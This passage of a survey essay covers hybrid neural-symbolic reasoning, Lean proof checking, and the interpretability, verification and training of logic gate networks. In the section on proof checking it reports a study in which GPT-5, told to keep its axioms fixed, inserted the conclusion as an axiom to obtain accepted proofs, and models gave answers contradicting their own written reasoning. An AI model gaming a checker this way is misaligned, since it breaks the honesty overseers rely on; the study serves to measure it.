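In a Zebra puzzle, the task is to work out from clues who lives in which house in a row, with which pet and so on. The clues state every condition, and the difficulty lies in trying combinations and going back when one fails, which solvers do well. In EntailmentBank, the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from statements in ordinary English, which leave much of their meaning implicit. People fill in the missing links without noticing, but a solver can't. The drop of 54 points probably overstates the problem, because the model saw no worked example for this task. On the hard Zebra puzzles, removing the worked example cut the score from 62.1% to 26.5%.

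Newer models have largely solved the translation for fully stated problems. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same solver that Chen used and 128 problems in English, including schedules, puzzles and graph problems. The model solved all of them in every run. Unlike Chen's translator, it could run its program, read the solver's error messages and try again. The hard problems took 7.7 executions on average, and the hardest, about assembling DNA sequences, took 26. The conditions favored the model, because Szeider had created the problems with its help and had refined the instructions on some of the easy ones.

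Language models can now also write the general rules for a whole subject. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, gave nine models an empty file, a solver and one hour to write a complete set of rules for answering questions about images. Three of the four strongest models reached 100% on CLEVR and between 92.8% and 98.8% on GQA, two of the three benchmarks. This weakens Chen's point that nobody can write the rules for every subject. It does so for both approaches, since an LNN or an LTN could in principle use machine-written rules too.

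Ordinary prose is still hard to translate into logic. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested how well language models and solvers decide whether a contract clause implies a given statement. The language models scored higher, partly because they relied on assumptions that the clause didn't contain. Solvers often returned "neutral" where a model had said that the statement followed. In law, users may want that strictness even though it lowers the score. However, the study found translation to be the main bottleneck, and explicit instructions to state every assumption didn't fix it.

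A wrong translation can also go unnoticed. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a reversed "greater than" sign. Suppose the original condition is "x is greater than 5" and the translation is "x is less than 5". A solver checking whether any number meets the condition will correctly return "yes" for both, so its verdict doesn't reveal that the translation changed the question.

### What a proof checker verifies

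The most impressive hybrid results come from mathematics, where language models write proofs in Lean, a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It states that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, cannot be computed by circuits of addition and multiplication gates whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs come with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that these certify the proofs well beyond what a journal normally demands.

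In LLM-SS, Clingo finds the derivation itself, whereas here the language model produces the derivation and Lean only checks it. Such results are strong evidence for keeping the check outside the network, but weaker evidence for keeping the reasoning outside, since a neural network did most of it.

They also complicate the argument about 640 gates, because a hybrid system's output can evidently be far less readable than a gate network. Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects that mathematicians will need years to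 reconstruct the ideas and won't be satisfied until they have.

But nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), established this within a day by confirming four things:

- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
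- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

The independent checkers matter because, as Aaronson points out, kernel bugs have let through proofs that 0 = 1. Only the first item requires a human to judge meaning, and only for a short statement. This is a better argument for the hybrid approach than Chen's because it replaces reading with checking, but it works only where somebody can state precisely what a correct answer is. No such statement exists for "this patient's cancer will return", so a checker would have nothing to compare the 640 gates with.

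Everyday questions also lack a vetted library. Lean's reference manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended meaning. When a model translates an English puzzle, it writes the axioms as well as the proof, and Lean's kernel accepts any axioms.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) measured how GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 use that freedom. The models received 303 problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to label true, false or uncertain, and wrote everything in Lean. In a single pass, they labelled 85% to 87% of problems correctly on FOLIO, the larger of the two problem sets, and they usually reported it when they couldn't find a proof.

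Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the models to keep their axioms fixed while looking for a proof, but GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of about 900 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion. Lean accepts such a proof because every statement follows from itself, but comparing the two stages reveals the added axiom. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start. The comparison misses this error because the two stages agree.

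A valid proof is also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and concluded "uncertain" in its written reasoning. It then answered "true", with a proof that Lean accepted, although the correct answer was "false". In another problem, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, obtained a valid proof and still answered "uncertain". Chen turned to solvers partly because nobody can tell whether a language model derived its answer from the steps it wrote, and checking a proof that the model wrote itself does not resolve this.

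## How much of a learned circuit a person can read

People can trust a machine-checked proof without reading it, but much of the appeal of built-in logic is that people should be able to read it. Researchers who call a network interpretable may mean any of four things:

- Naming the gates: a person can look up which logical operation each neuron performs.
- Following one decision: a person can trace how the network reached a particular answer.
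- Stating the whole function: a person can describe in a sentence or two what the network does with every input.
- Proving a property: a program can establish that something holds for every input, for example that the network never treats two applicants differently because of their sex.

A network can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the argument about Chen's 640 gates showed.

### Naming the gates

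A person can read the gates of a discretised logic gate network without any analysis, whereas identifying gates in an ordinary network takes a lot of analysis and may have no single right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every explanation of a certain kind.

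They first listed every part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each part, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, treating a neuron's lower output values as 0 and its higher ones as 1. A reading counted as valid if all the gates fitted together. Each part had 536 valid readings on average.

Larger networks had more readings. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 parts that performed this task.

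Many readings are possible because different circuits can compute the same function. For example, "A XOR B" can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. All 56 give the same output for each of the four possible inputs, so comparing a network's inputs and outputs cannot show which formula it uses.

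Built-in gates remove part of this ambiguity. The gates and wires are the computation, so a reader can look up which of the 56 formulas a logic gate network contains. But a second training run with different wiring may produce another formula that works just as well, so finding "A or B" in the circuit doesn't show that "A or B" is a meaningful category in the data. Names assigned in advance don't guarantee meaning either, as the reasoning shortcuts of LTNs show.

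Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Understanding why the network gives its answers requires a reason to prefer one explanation, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest still left more than one.

### Formulas recovered from ordinary networks

Some ordinary networks are easier to read than one would expect from these numbers. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained an ordinary network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula of eight pairs: "inputs 3 and 11, or inputs 9 and 13, or ...". They then recovered the formula from the weights alone.

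The weights looked random until the researchers placed the two inputs of each pair side by side and kept only the neurons that push the answer towards "true". The two partners then had almost identical weights. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on the same six neurons. When both inputs are 1, their combined weights are enough to activate all six.

Inputs 3 and 4 are not partners and share only two of these neurons. When both inputs are 1, the two neurons produce a weak false signal, and another neuron cancels it. No neuron stands for a single pair. One responds to four of the eight pairs, although there were enough neurons for each pair to have two of its own. A gate in the first layer of a logic gate network can't mix pairs this way, because it has only two inputs.

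To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues paired each input with the input that had the most similar weights, ignoring their signs. If the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well, this method nearly always found all the pairs. So a person can sometimes read exact logic out of a network that has no built-in gates.

The method depended on knowing that the formula consisted of pairs, and most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer. The formula also used only AND and OR, without NOT. Any such function has a single shortest form as a list of alternatives, so there was one right answer to find. This is why the result is compatible with that of Méloux and colleagues, who asked which internal steps compute a function rather than which function the network computes.

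The network itself also makes errors on longer formulas. In tests where each alternative had four inputs, errors began when the number of alternatives reached the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of room for separate weight patterns. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) attempts a similar recovery on a much larger scale by converting every block of a trained attention network into logical rules.

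### Training that guarantees AND, OR and XOR

Another way to be sure of the gates is to learn the circuit first and build the network from it. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do this in five steps:

1. Estimate how much each input matters, from pairs of training examples that differ only in that input. The more often the answer changes, the more the input matters.
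2. Keep only the most important inputs, for example six, and fill in a truth table of 64 rows. Each row gets the majority answer of the examples that match it. Ties and rows without examples stay open.
3. Run Espresso, an established program for simplifying logic, which finds a short formula of ANDs joined by OR. It fills the open rows in whatever way keeps the formula short.
4. Mark the examples that the formula gets wrong and learn another formula that predicts these errors. Join the two with XOR, so that the new formula reverses the old answer wherever it returns 1. Repeat up to 20 times.
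5. Translate the finished circuit into an ordinary network.

The translation is exact. It uses the function ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. If s is the sum of r inputs, their AND is ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r). For two inputs of 1, this gives ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1. If either input is 0, both terms are 0.

The guarantee covers small groups of neurons rather than single ones, and it holds only for inputs of exactly 0 and 1. Further training of the finished network by gradient descent can also remove the guarantee. The method itself does not use gradient descent, unlike all the designs described so far.

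The certified gates can also combine into the wrong rule. In the tests, the correct answer was a randomly chosen function of some of the input bits. When eight of 15 bits mattered and each formula could use eight, the method reached 99.3% accuracy with 1,000 examples, while an ordinary network of the same depth and width reached 72.7%. When eight of 20 bits mattered but each formula could use only six, the method reached 91.8% even after seeing all of the roughly one million possible inputs, while the ordinary network reached 100%.

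Ghoukasian and Kratsios chose AND, OR and XOR partly because they correspond to everyday words. They left out majority, a gate that returns 1 when most of its inputs are 1. They cite research in which people checked statements with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than statements with "all" or "some". Logic gate networks end in a similar operation, a group sum that compares the votes for each class.

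### Following one decision

The vote matters in the clearest published example of a traced decision. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha used a larger network to help train a differentiable logic network (DLN) to recognise hepatitis C. The DLN reached 93.6% accuracy using only four of the 12 available features, so its whole circuit fits in one diagram.

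The researchers traced the result for one patient who had the disease. "Disease" got 8 votes and "healthy" got 7. Working back from the "disease" side, they found five conditions that the patient met, all about enzymes in the blood:

| Enzyme | Conditions met (units per litre) |
|---|---|
| Alkaline phosphatase (ALP) | above 40.16; above 40.62 |
| Aspartate aminotransferase (AST) | at most 55.70; at most 55.09 |
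| Gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT) | at most 36.22 |

An ALP above 40.62 is also above 40.16, and an AST below 55.09 is also below the other AST limit. Suh and Jha therefore summarise the five conditions as three: the network classified the patient as diseased because ALP was above 40.62, AST was below 55.09 and GGT was below about 36.

Such an explanation is sufficient if every patient who meets the three conditions gets the same result. The published trace doesn't establish this. At best, the conditions guarantee the eight votes for "disease". The explanation omits the conditions behind the seven votes for "healthy", so if another patient met the same three conditions but otherwise had different values, "healthy" might get nine votes and win. Suh and Jha don't report checking whether the circuit makes that impossible. With four features and a limited number of thresholds, a computer could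 try every case.

The summary also leaves out how close the decision was. The two ALP conditions are nearly the same, and together they work like a weight. A patient with an ALP of 40.4 meets one and fails the other. If the failed condition decides even one vote, this small change in ALP produces a 7–7 tie.

Tracing does let a specialist notice and question odd conditions. Doctors usually regard raised AST and GGT as signs of liver damage, so it is odd that values below a limit count towards disease here. There may be a good explanation, since the list of conditions leaves out how the gates combine them. Noticing and questioning the oddity would be much harder with thousands of unlabelled weights.

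The benefit shrinks as the network grows. A full trace of even the smallest logic gate network for colour photographs would have to account for up to 12,000 votes.

### Stating the whole function

For most data, nobody knows the correct rule, so nobody can judge how well a circuit expresses it. The Game of Life is an exception because its rule is known. As Carlini explains in *Improved Logic Gates on Conway's Game of Life*, a cell will be alive in the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive.

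The next state of a cell depends on nine bits, one for the cell and eight for its neighbours, so there are 512 possible patterns. Miotti and colleagues trained their circuit on all 512 and it got every one right, so it computes the rule exactly.

The circuit has 3,199 gates, but most of them only copy one of their inputs, leaving 336 active gates. A person who knows the rule can build it from 26 two-input gates. The main component of that smaller circuit is the full adder, a standard group of five gates that adds three bits and returns a ones digit and a carry worth 2.

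1. Three full adders and a two-gate half adder, which adds only two bits, count the living neighbours. They use 17 gates and return one ones digit and four carries.
2. The count is 2 or 3 exactly when one of the four carries is 1. Testing for that takes seven gates.
3. If the count is 2 or 3, the cell lives when the ones digit is 1, which means three neighbours, or when the cell is already alive. That takes an OR and an AND.

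A person can explain the purpose of every gate in this design. The trained circuit does the same job with about 13 times as many gates, and nothing in its training encouraged counting.

### What simplification can recover

Simple pruning would probably reduce the Game of Life circuit to fewer than 336 gates. In another experiment, Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit to turn random cells into a checkerboard. It had 22 active gates, but only five were left after they deleted those with no path to the output. They don't report the same step for the Game of Life.

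A person can read all five gates without knowing what they do when thousands of cells apply them repeatedly. The researchers had to run the checkerboard circuit to find that it works on a much larger grid than the one used in training. Running it also showed that the pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours that direction.

Simplification programs go further than pruning. They merge gates that always return the same value and shorten formulas, for example by replacing "A and (A or B)" with A. Every step preserves the truth table, so the simplified circuit is as correct as the original. Simplification can also show that an input does not affect the output.

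Finding the smallest possible circuit is usually impractical. The mathematics blog cp4space describes an exhaustive search for the smallest circuits of functions with five inputs, which took about five days on a rented computer with 96 processor threads and 768 gigabytes of memory. The search found all the smallest circuits for every function that needs at most 11 gates. Apart from equivalent versions, only one function needs 12, and finding all of its smallest circuits would have taken too much computation. Five inputs allow about 4.3 billion functions, while the nine inputs of the Game of Life allow 2^512, a number with 155 digits.

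Even a perfectly simplified formula may not look like the rule. Some programs, such as Espresso, produce a list of alternatives, each of which is an AND of conditions. The shortest correct list for the Game of Life has 84 alternatives with eight conditions each. There are 56 for the ways to choose three living neighbours out of eight, and 28 for the ways to choose two. The English sentence is short because it uses the idea of counting neighbours, which a program limited to AND, OR and NOT cannot express briefly.

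A person who suspects that the rule is about counting can confirm it without reading any gates. Sorting the 512 rows of the truth table by the number of living neighbours and the state of the cell gives 18 groups, and all the rows in a group have the same output. The rule can then be stated in a sentence. But this method uses the truth table rather than the circuit, and the table doubles in length with every additional input. For a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, it would have 2^784 rows.

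### Tests with human readers

No published study appears to have tested how well people understand a trained logic gate network. The closest evidence comes from tests with other kinds of logic.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) measured how people use lists of if-then rules, which the researchers wrote by hand to imitate machine-made ones. Nearly every increase in complexity slowed readers. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. A later version of the work, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), used rules about recipes and medical cases and measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction.

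A learned circuit is likely to do badly by this standard, because each gate defines a new, unnamed intermediate result. A reader of the 336-gate Game of Life circuit would therefore face hundreds of new concepts, whereas the English rule has only "alive" and "neighbour".

Training in logic may help less than experts expect. *STL* (2023) asked 62 people, including some experts, to judge whether rules in temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, would make a system behave safely and complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, and the experts were overconfident. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) looked for common misunderstandings by asking people to translate between temporal logic and English. Gates without a time element should be easier to understand, so these results don't carry over directly, but they are evidence against assuming that people understand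 a formula because its meaning is exact.

Explanations of ordinary language models have had at least a small test of this kind. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested three types of explanation, including traced circuits, on 18 computer science students, with three multiple-choice questions about each type. The students rated the circuit page significantly better than a page of heat maps showing which parts of the text had influenced the model. Students with more experience of language models did not score significantly higher, though the group was too small to rule out a difference.

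### Proving a property by machine

A program can check a circuit that is far too large for a person to read. The usual method turns the check into a satisfiability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. Programs called SAT solvers search for truth values that make every statement true, or prove that there are none.

Translating a gate is simple. If c is the output of "A AND B", three statements fix its value:

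- c is false, or A is true.
- c is false, or B is true.
- c is true, or A is false, or B is false.

A gate with inputs a and b and output c can be written as a few short statements that are all true exactly when c is what the gate would return. An XOR takes four such statements. Gates can also add up the votes, for example when arranged as full adders, so the whole network becomes a long list of short statements. Ordinary networks are harder to translate because of their arithmetic.

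Researchers can test a loan network for fairness by putting two copies of its circuit into the solver's list of statements. Both copies receive the same applicant, except that one is a man and the other a woman. A final statement requires the two results to differ. Any solution the solver finds is a pair of applicants whom the network treats differently. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the network treats every such pair the same, including applicants who appear in no dataset.

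*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applied this method to fairness and to robustness, meaning that a small change in the input doesn't change the answer. No useful classifier can be robust everywhere, since two almost identical inputs on either side of a dividing line must get different answers. The verification therefore required both properties only where the network's confidence is above a threshold. A decision as close as 8 votes to 7 could easily fall below that threshold and have no guarantee.

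The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and the example queries took less than 10 seconds each. But the solver failed to verify the larger networks for German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, within the eight-hour limit. Solving time can grow very quickly with circuit size, and the largest of these networks had only about 900 gates, compared with 48,000 in the smaller of the 2022 networks for handwritten digits.

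Such a proof also covers only the property as stated. For example, a network that never receives the applicant's sex automatically passes the fairness test, even if it relies on other information that reveals the applicant's sex.

The same method could settle the question about the hepatitis patient. The three conditions would be added to the list of statements, along with the requirement that "healthy" wins. If the solver proved that no patient fits all the statements, the explanation would be sufficient after all.

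When a solver reports that no solution exists, users have to trust that it has no bugs, unless it also writes a proof that a separate program can check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) developed such proofs for networks whose neurons take in and return single bits but compute weighted sums instead of logic gates. It reports complete, checkable proofs for 99% of the questions about whether a counterexample exists, up from 62% with the best earlier methods, and for 86% of the questions about how many counterexamples there are, up from 4%.

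Some properties of a circuit follow from the type of gate, so checking them doesn't require a solver. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) studies networks whose gates have a third value, "unknown". In this logic, "false AND unknown" is false, because the missing value can't change the result, while "true AND unknown" is unknown. Losing an input can therefore turn a definite answer into "unknown" but never reverse it, provided every gate in the circuit behaves this way. Discretising the trained network still reduces its accuracy somewhat.

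## What it takes to train deeper and larger gate networks

Solvers have verified logic gate networks of about 900 gates at most, far too few to recognise photographs. Logic gate networks are harder to enlarge than ordinary neural networks. In the 2022 tests, quadrupling the number of gates raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.4 points, and until 2024 these networks worked well only up to about six layers.

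Each gate has only two inputs, so an output gate in a network of n layers can depend on at most 2^n input bits. That is 64 bits for six layers, while a CIFAR-10 image encoded with three thresholds has 9,216. More layers would let each output gate use more of the image, if gradient descent could train them.

### Why the training signal fades

Corrections travel backwards through the layers, and each gate multiplies them by its slope. In a new logic gate network these slopes are close to zero, because the complement (negation) of every gate is also among the 16. When a gate returns g, its complement returns 1 − g. If their probabilities are p and q, together they contribute

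pg + q(1 − g) = q + (p − q)g

to the neuron's output. The slope of this expression is the slope of g multiplied by p − q. When p and q are equal, the pair adds a constant and no slope at all. This is why an even mixture of all 16 gates always returns 0.5, and its slope is zero in both inputs.

A real network starts from random numbers, so p − q is rarely exactly zero, but the differences are small and mostly cancel out over the eight pairs. Petersen and colleagues found in 2024 that each gate shrinks the correction to between 0.1 and 0.2 of its size, so less than 0.01% of it is left after six layers. In a 40-layer network, Rüttgers and colleagues measured a reduction to about 10^−34 of the original size, which is too small for the early layers to learn anything.

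### Starting each gate as a wire

To keep corrections from fading as they pass back through the layers, Petersen and colleagues in 2024 started every neuron close to the gate "A", which outputs its first input and ignores the second. They set the adjustable number for this gate to 5 and the other 15 numbers to 0. Since e^5 is about 148, the softmax gives "A" a probability of 148/163, or 91%, and each of the others 0.6%. Seven of the eight pairs of opposite gates then cancel exactly, leaving only "A" and NOT A, so the neuron's slope in its first input is 0.908 − 0.006, or about 0.9. After 15 layers, 21% of the correction is left. In a network with 15 trainable layers, the change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.18% to 84.99%.

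The number 5 is a compromise. With 3 instead, the slope would be 0.54, and about 0.01% of the correction would remain after 15 layers. A much larger number would give the other 15 gates starting probabilities so low that training could rarely raise them.

Apart from the pass-through gate, no single gate works as a starting point for every neuron. Suppose all neurons started as AND gates and the first layer received inputs of 0.5. The first three layers would return 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004. The slopes would also shrink towards zero, because the slope of a product AND with respect to one input equals the other input. A mixture of AND and OR gates avoids this. Rüttgers and colleagues found that the mixture kept values close to 0 and 1, but at 80 layers the network lost much more accuracy in discretisation than one that started with pass-through gates.

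The proposed explanation is that pass-through gates make the layers learn in order. Each neuron starts slightly uncertain, and the uncertainty adds up over many layers, so the values reaching the late layers are close to 0.5. When both inputs are 0.5, all four rows of a neuron's truth table receive the same correction, and the neuron keeps passing one input through unchanged. The early layers settle first. As their outputs become more definite, the later layers begin to learn, so the circuit in effect grows deeper during training.

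### Four numbers instead of sixteen

Pass-through gates reduce the cancellation but leave its source in place, since every neuron still has separate numbers for each gate and its complement. Most of those 16 numbers are redundant. As in Chen's network, four are enough, because every relaxed gate has the form

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

AND has the coefficients 0, 0, 0 and 1, for example, and XOR has 0, 1, 1 and −2. The reason is that a gate's truth table fixes its formula. If t₀₀, t₀₁, t₁₀ and t₁₁ are its outputs for the four rows, the product relaxation is

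t₀₀(1 − a)(1 − b) + t₀₁(1 − a)b + t₁₀a(1 − b) + t₁₁ab

Multiplying this out gives c₀ = t₀₀, c₁ = t₁₀ − t₀₀, c₂ = t₀₁ − t₀₀ and c₃ = t₀₀ − t₀₁ − t₁₀ + t₁₁.

A weighted average of such formulas has the same form, so four numbers are enough to describe any blend of the 16 gates. The neuron described earlier, with 10% AND, 20% OR and 70% XOR, computes 0.9a + 0.9b − 1.5ab. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 this gives 0.63, as before.

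Chen's network trains the four coefficients, whereas Rüttgers and colleagues train the four truth-table entries directly and keep each between 0 and 1. This version, published in October 2025, makes the model four times smaller. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, an 80-layer network of the original kind needed 222,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy. The four-number version passed that accuracy after 26,000 steps, 8.5 times fewer. Each step was also faster when the network processed one image at a time, with the backward pass up to 1.86 times as fast, but this advantage faded with large batches.

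The four-number gate still needs the pass-through start. If all four entries begin near 0.5, the output barely depends on the inputs, and the correction again shrinks to 10^−16 of its size over 40 layers. Weight decay, a common training aid that pulls all adjustable numbers towards 0, also has to be turned off, because here a number near 0 stands for an entry near 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1.

With both changes, adding layers no longer harmed accuracy, but beyond a certain depth it didn't help either. Rüttgers and colleagues suspected that the fixed random wiring and the coarse encoding of the images prevented further gains.

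Gates with more inputs also become practical. A six-input gate has 2^64 possible truth tables, which is too many to blend, but each table has only 64 entries to train. Many programmable chips are made of six-input lookup tables, which could hold such gates directly.

### Training with definite gates

The redundant numbers also contribute to the discretisation gap. Suppose a neuron is 40% "A", 30% "B" and 30% OR. It returns 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for the four rows of the truth table. The nearest gate is OR, which returns 0, 1, 1 and 1. But discretisation usually keeps the most likely gate, so the neuron becomes "A" and returns 0 in the second row instead of the 0.6 it returned during training. In the four-number version, discretisation rounds each entry to 0 or 1, which always gives the nearest gate. When Rüttgers and colleagues made a convolutional network five times as deep, the four-number version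 was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the original. The two versions were only a few points apart before discretisation, so most of the difference came from that step.

Another approach is to use definite gates during training, so that little has to change afterwards. Yousefi and colleagues add random noise to a neuron's 16 numbers at every step and use the gate with the highest result. Because the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, each gate is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. The neuron in the earlier example would act as an XOR in 70% of the steps, an OR in 20% and an AND in 10%. A definite choice has no useful slope, so the backward pass calculates slopes as if the neuron had returned a soft blend. This is called a straight-through estimator.

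On a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network with 256,000 neurons per layer, the method cut the discretisation gap by 98% and reached the original network's best accuracy 4.5 times as fast. Every neuron settled on a gate, whereas almost half failed to in the original. The gap also grew with depth in the original network but stayed small with the new method. The noise helps by itself because, during training, it penalises solutions that a slight change in the numbers would ruin. Adding the straight-through estimator narrowed the gap further but slowed learning a little.

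The method has its own temperature, which sets how strongly the soft blend favours the leading gate. Values between 0.1 and 1 gave similar final accuracy, about 56% to 58%, but the network took about twice as long to reach it at 1 as at 0.25. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, reports that the noisy version collapses at low temperatures, and that choosing a single gate in the forward pass is what removes the mismatch between the trained blend and the final gate.

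*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that choosing each neuron's most likely gate can produce a poor circuit, even if every neuron gives almost all its probability to one gate and the relaxed network is optimal. In the proof, 1,000 neurons each give 99% probability to "always false" and 1% to "always true", and the network adds up their outputs. During training the sum is 10. After discretisation every neuron is "always false" and the sum is 0, although a circuit with ten "always true" gates would have kept it at 10.

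That network is artificial, but measurements on real ones agree with it. When Gerlach fixed a neuron's gate, the certainty of the neuron's gate choice poorly predicted how much the loss changed. Choosing gates by their estimated effect on the loss did no better, because the estimate is reliable only for small changes and the gates chosen this way usually involved large ones. The timing of discretisation mattered more. Switching every neuron to its most likely gate 400,000 steps into a 600,000-step run gave 66.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.6% when the switch came after training. Fixing neurons one at a time did no better on this network. It gave 66.3% when each neuron's timing was based on the estimated effect on the loss, and 64.1% when it was based on the certainty of the neuron's gate choice.

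### Keeping the input within reach

Steady gradients and definite gates were not enough to make deep networks worthwhile when the wiring was random. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave randomly wired networks both the pass-through start and the straight-through estimator. Gradients stayed large in nearly every layer, but accuracy still fell as the networks got deeper.

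One proposed explanation for why deep gate networks are hard to train is that random wiring mixes paths. On average, each gate feeds two gates in the next layer, which feed four in the layer after that. In a network 12,000 gates wide, an early gate influences nearly all the output gates after about 14 layers, so it receives corrections for every class at once. Some of these corrections fade on the way back and others conflict, so their sum is a poor guide to what the gate should compute.

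Their wiring, published in July 2026, keeps the paths separate by giving each gate one input from the gate in the same position in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. Each output gate therefore has its own chain of gates, which takes in one more bit of the image at each layer. Training also chooses that bit, from 32 randomly drawn candidates per gate. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 12,000 gates per layer.

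| Layers | Random wiring | Chains with direct access to the image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| 150 | 47.9% | 56.5% |

The private chain seems essential. When An and colleagues let each gate choose its other input from several gates in the previous layer, accuracy rose slightly at four layers but fell by up to one point at 50 layers.

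These networks use little of their depth. In a trained 100-layer circuit, 88.4% of the gates only passed the chain's value on, and 11.4% combined it with a bit of the image. Each chain averages about 11 such combinations, so a typical output gate represents a formula with roughly a dozen conditions. A person could read one such formula far more easily than a network of shared gates, but the group sum would still add up 1,200 of them for each class.

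Improving accuracy by adding layers also takes many gates. The 150-layer network has 1.8 million gates. A four-layer network of the same design, with 128,000 gates per layer, has only 512,000 and was slightly more accurate, at 57.3%. The best result, 59.6%, took 80 layers of that width, or 10.24 million gates. An and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show an advantage for depth when the number of gates is fixed.

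Other work lets training choose the wiring more freely. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026), each of the 16 operations inside a neuron has its own pair of inputs, so selecting an operation during training also selects its inputs. The method regularly replaces unpromising connections with new ones.

### Small trees of gates for photographs

The largest gain on photographs came from convolution, which ordinary networks had used for decades. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. In 2024 Petersen and colleagues built such detectors from gates arranged in a tree. In a tree with three levels, four gates read eight bits from a patch of 3 × 3 positions, two gates combine their outputs, and one gate returns the result. The wiring inside the patch is random, but training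 chooses the seven gates, and all positions share them.

After each set of detectors, an OR over each 2 × 2 block of positions shrinks the image while recording whether a pattern occurred anywhere in the block. Training made the detectors respond less often, which kept the repeated ORs from turning nearly everything into 1s, and the average output returned to about 50%.

The resulting networks needed far fewer gates than earlier designs built from one-bit weights or lookup tables. The table compares them at similar accuracy on CIFAR-10.

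| Gate trees | Accuracy | Earlier design | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.08 million gates | 71.01% | TTNet | 70.75% | 189 million |
| 16 million gates | 80.17% | FINN | 80.10% | 901 million |
| 28.9 million gates | 84.99% | LUTNet | 84.95% | 1,290 million |
| 61 million gates | 86.29% | XNOR-Net | 86.28% | 1,780 million |

Removing the OR step from the 28.9-million-gate network lowered its accuracy to 81.45%, and replacing the three-level trees with single gates lowered it to 80.98%. Starting from random gates had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 76.18%.

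Size accounts for only part of the improvement down the table. The three larger networks also received finer colour values and the outputs of edge and curve detectors that were ready-made rather than learned. These extra inputs probably explain part of the jump from 71% to 80%.

On a programmable chip, the 16-million-gate network classified an image in 24 nanoseconds, compared with 45.6 microseconds for FINN.

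### When extra gates repeat each other

A convolutional network can also grow wider, with more detectors (gate trees) at each position. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, from October 2026, shows why this soon stops helping. It compares pairs of trees in the same layer, position by position, and counts the rows in which their gates' truth tables differ. OR and XOR differ in one row, and AND and XOR in three. Two trees differed by 3.05 rows on average when the first layer had 128 trees, but by only 1.86 when it had 512, which means that much of the added width went into trees that did nearly the same thing.

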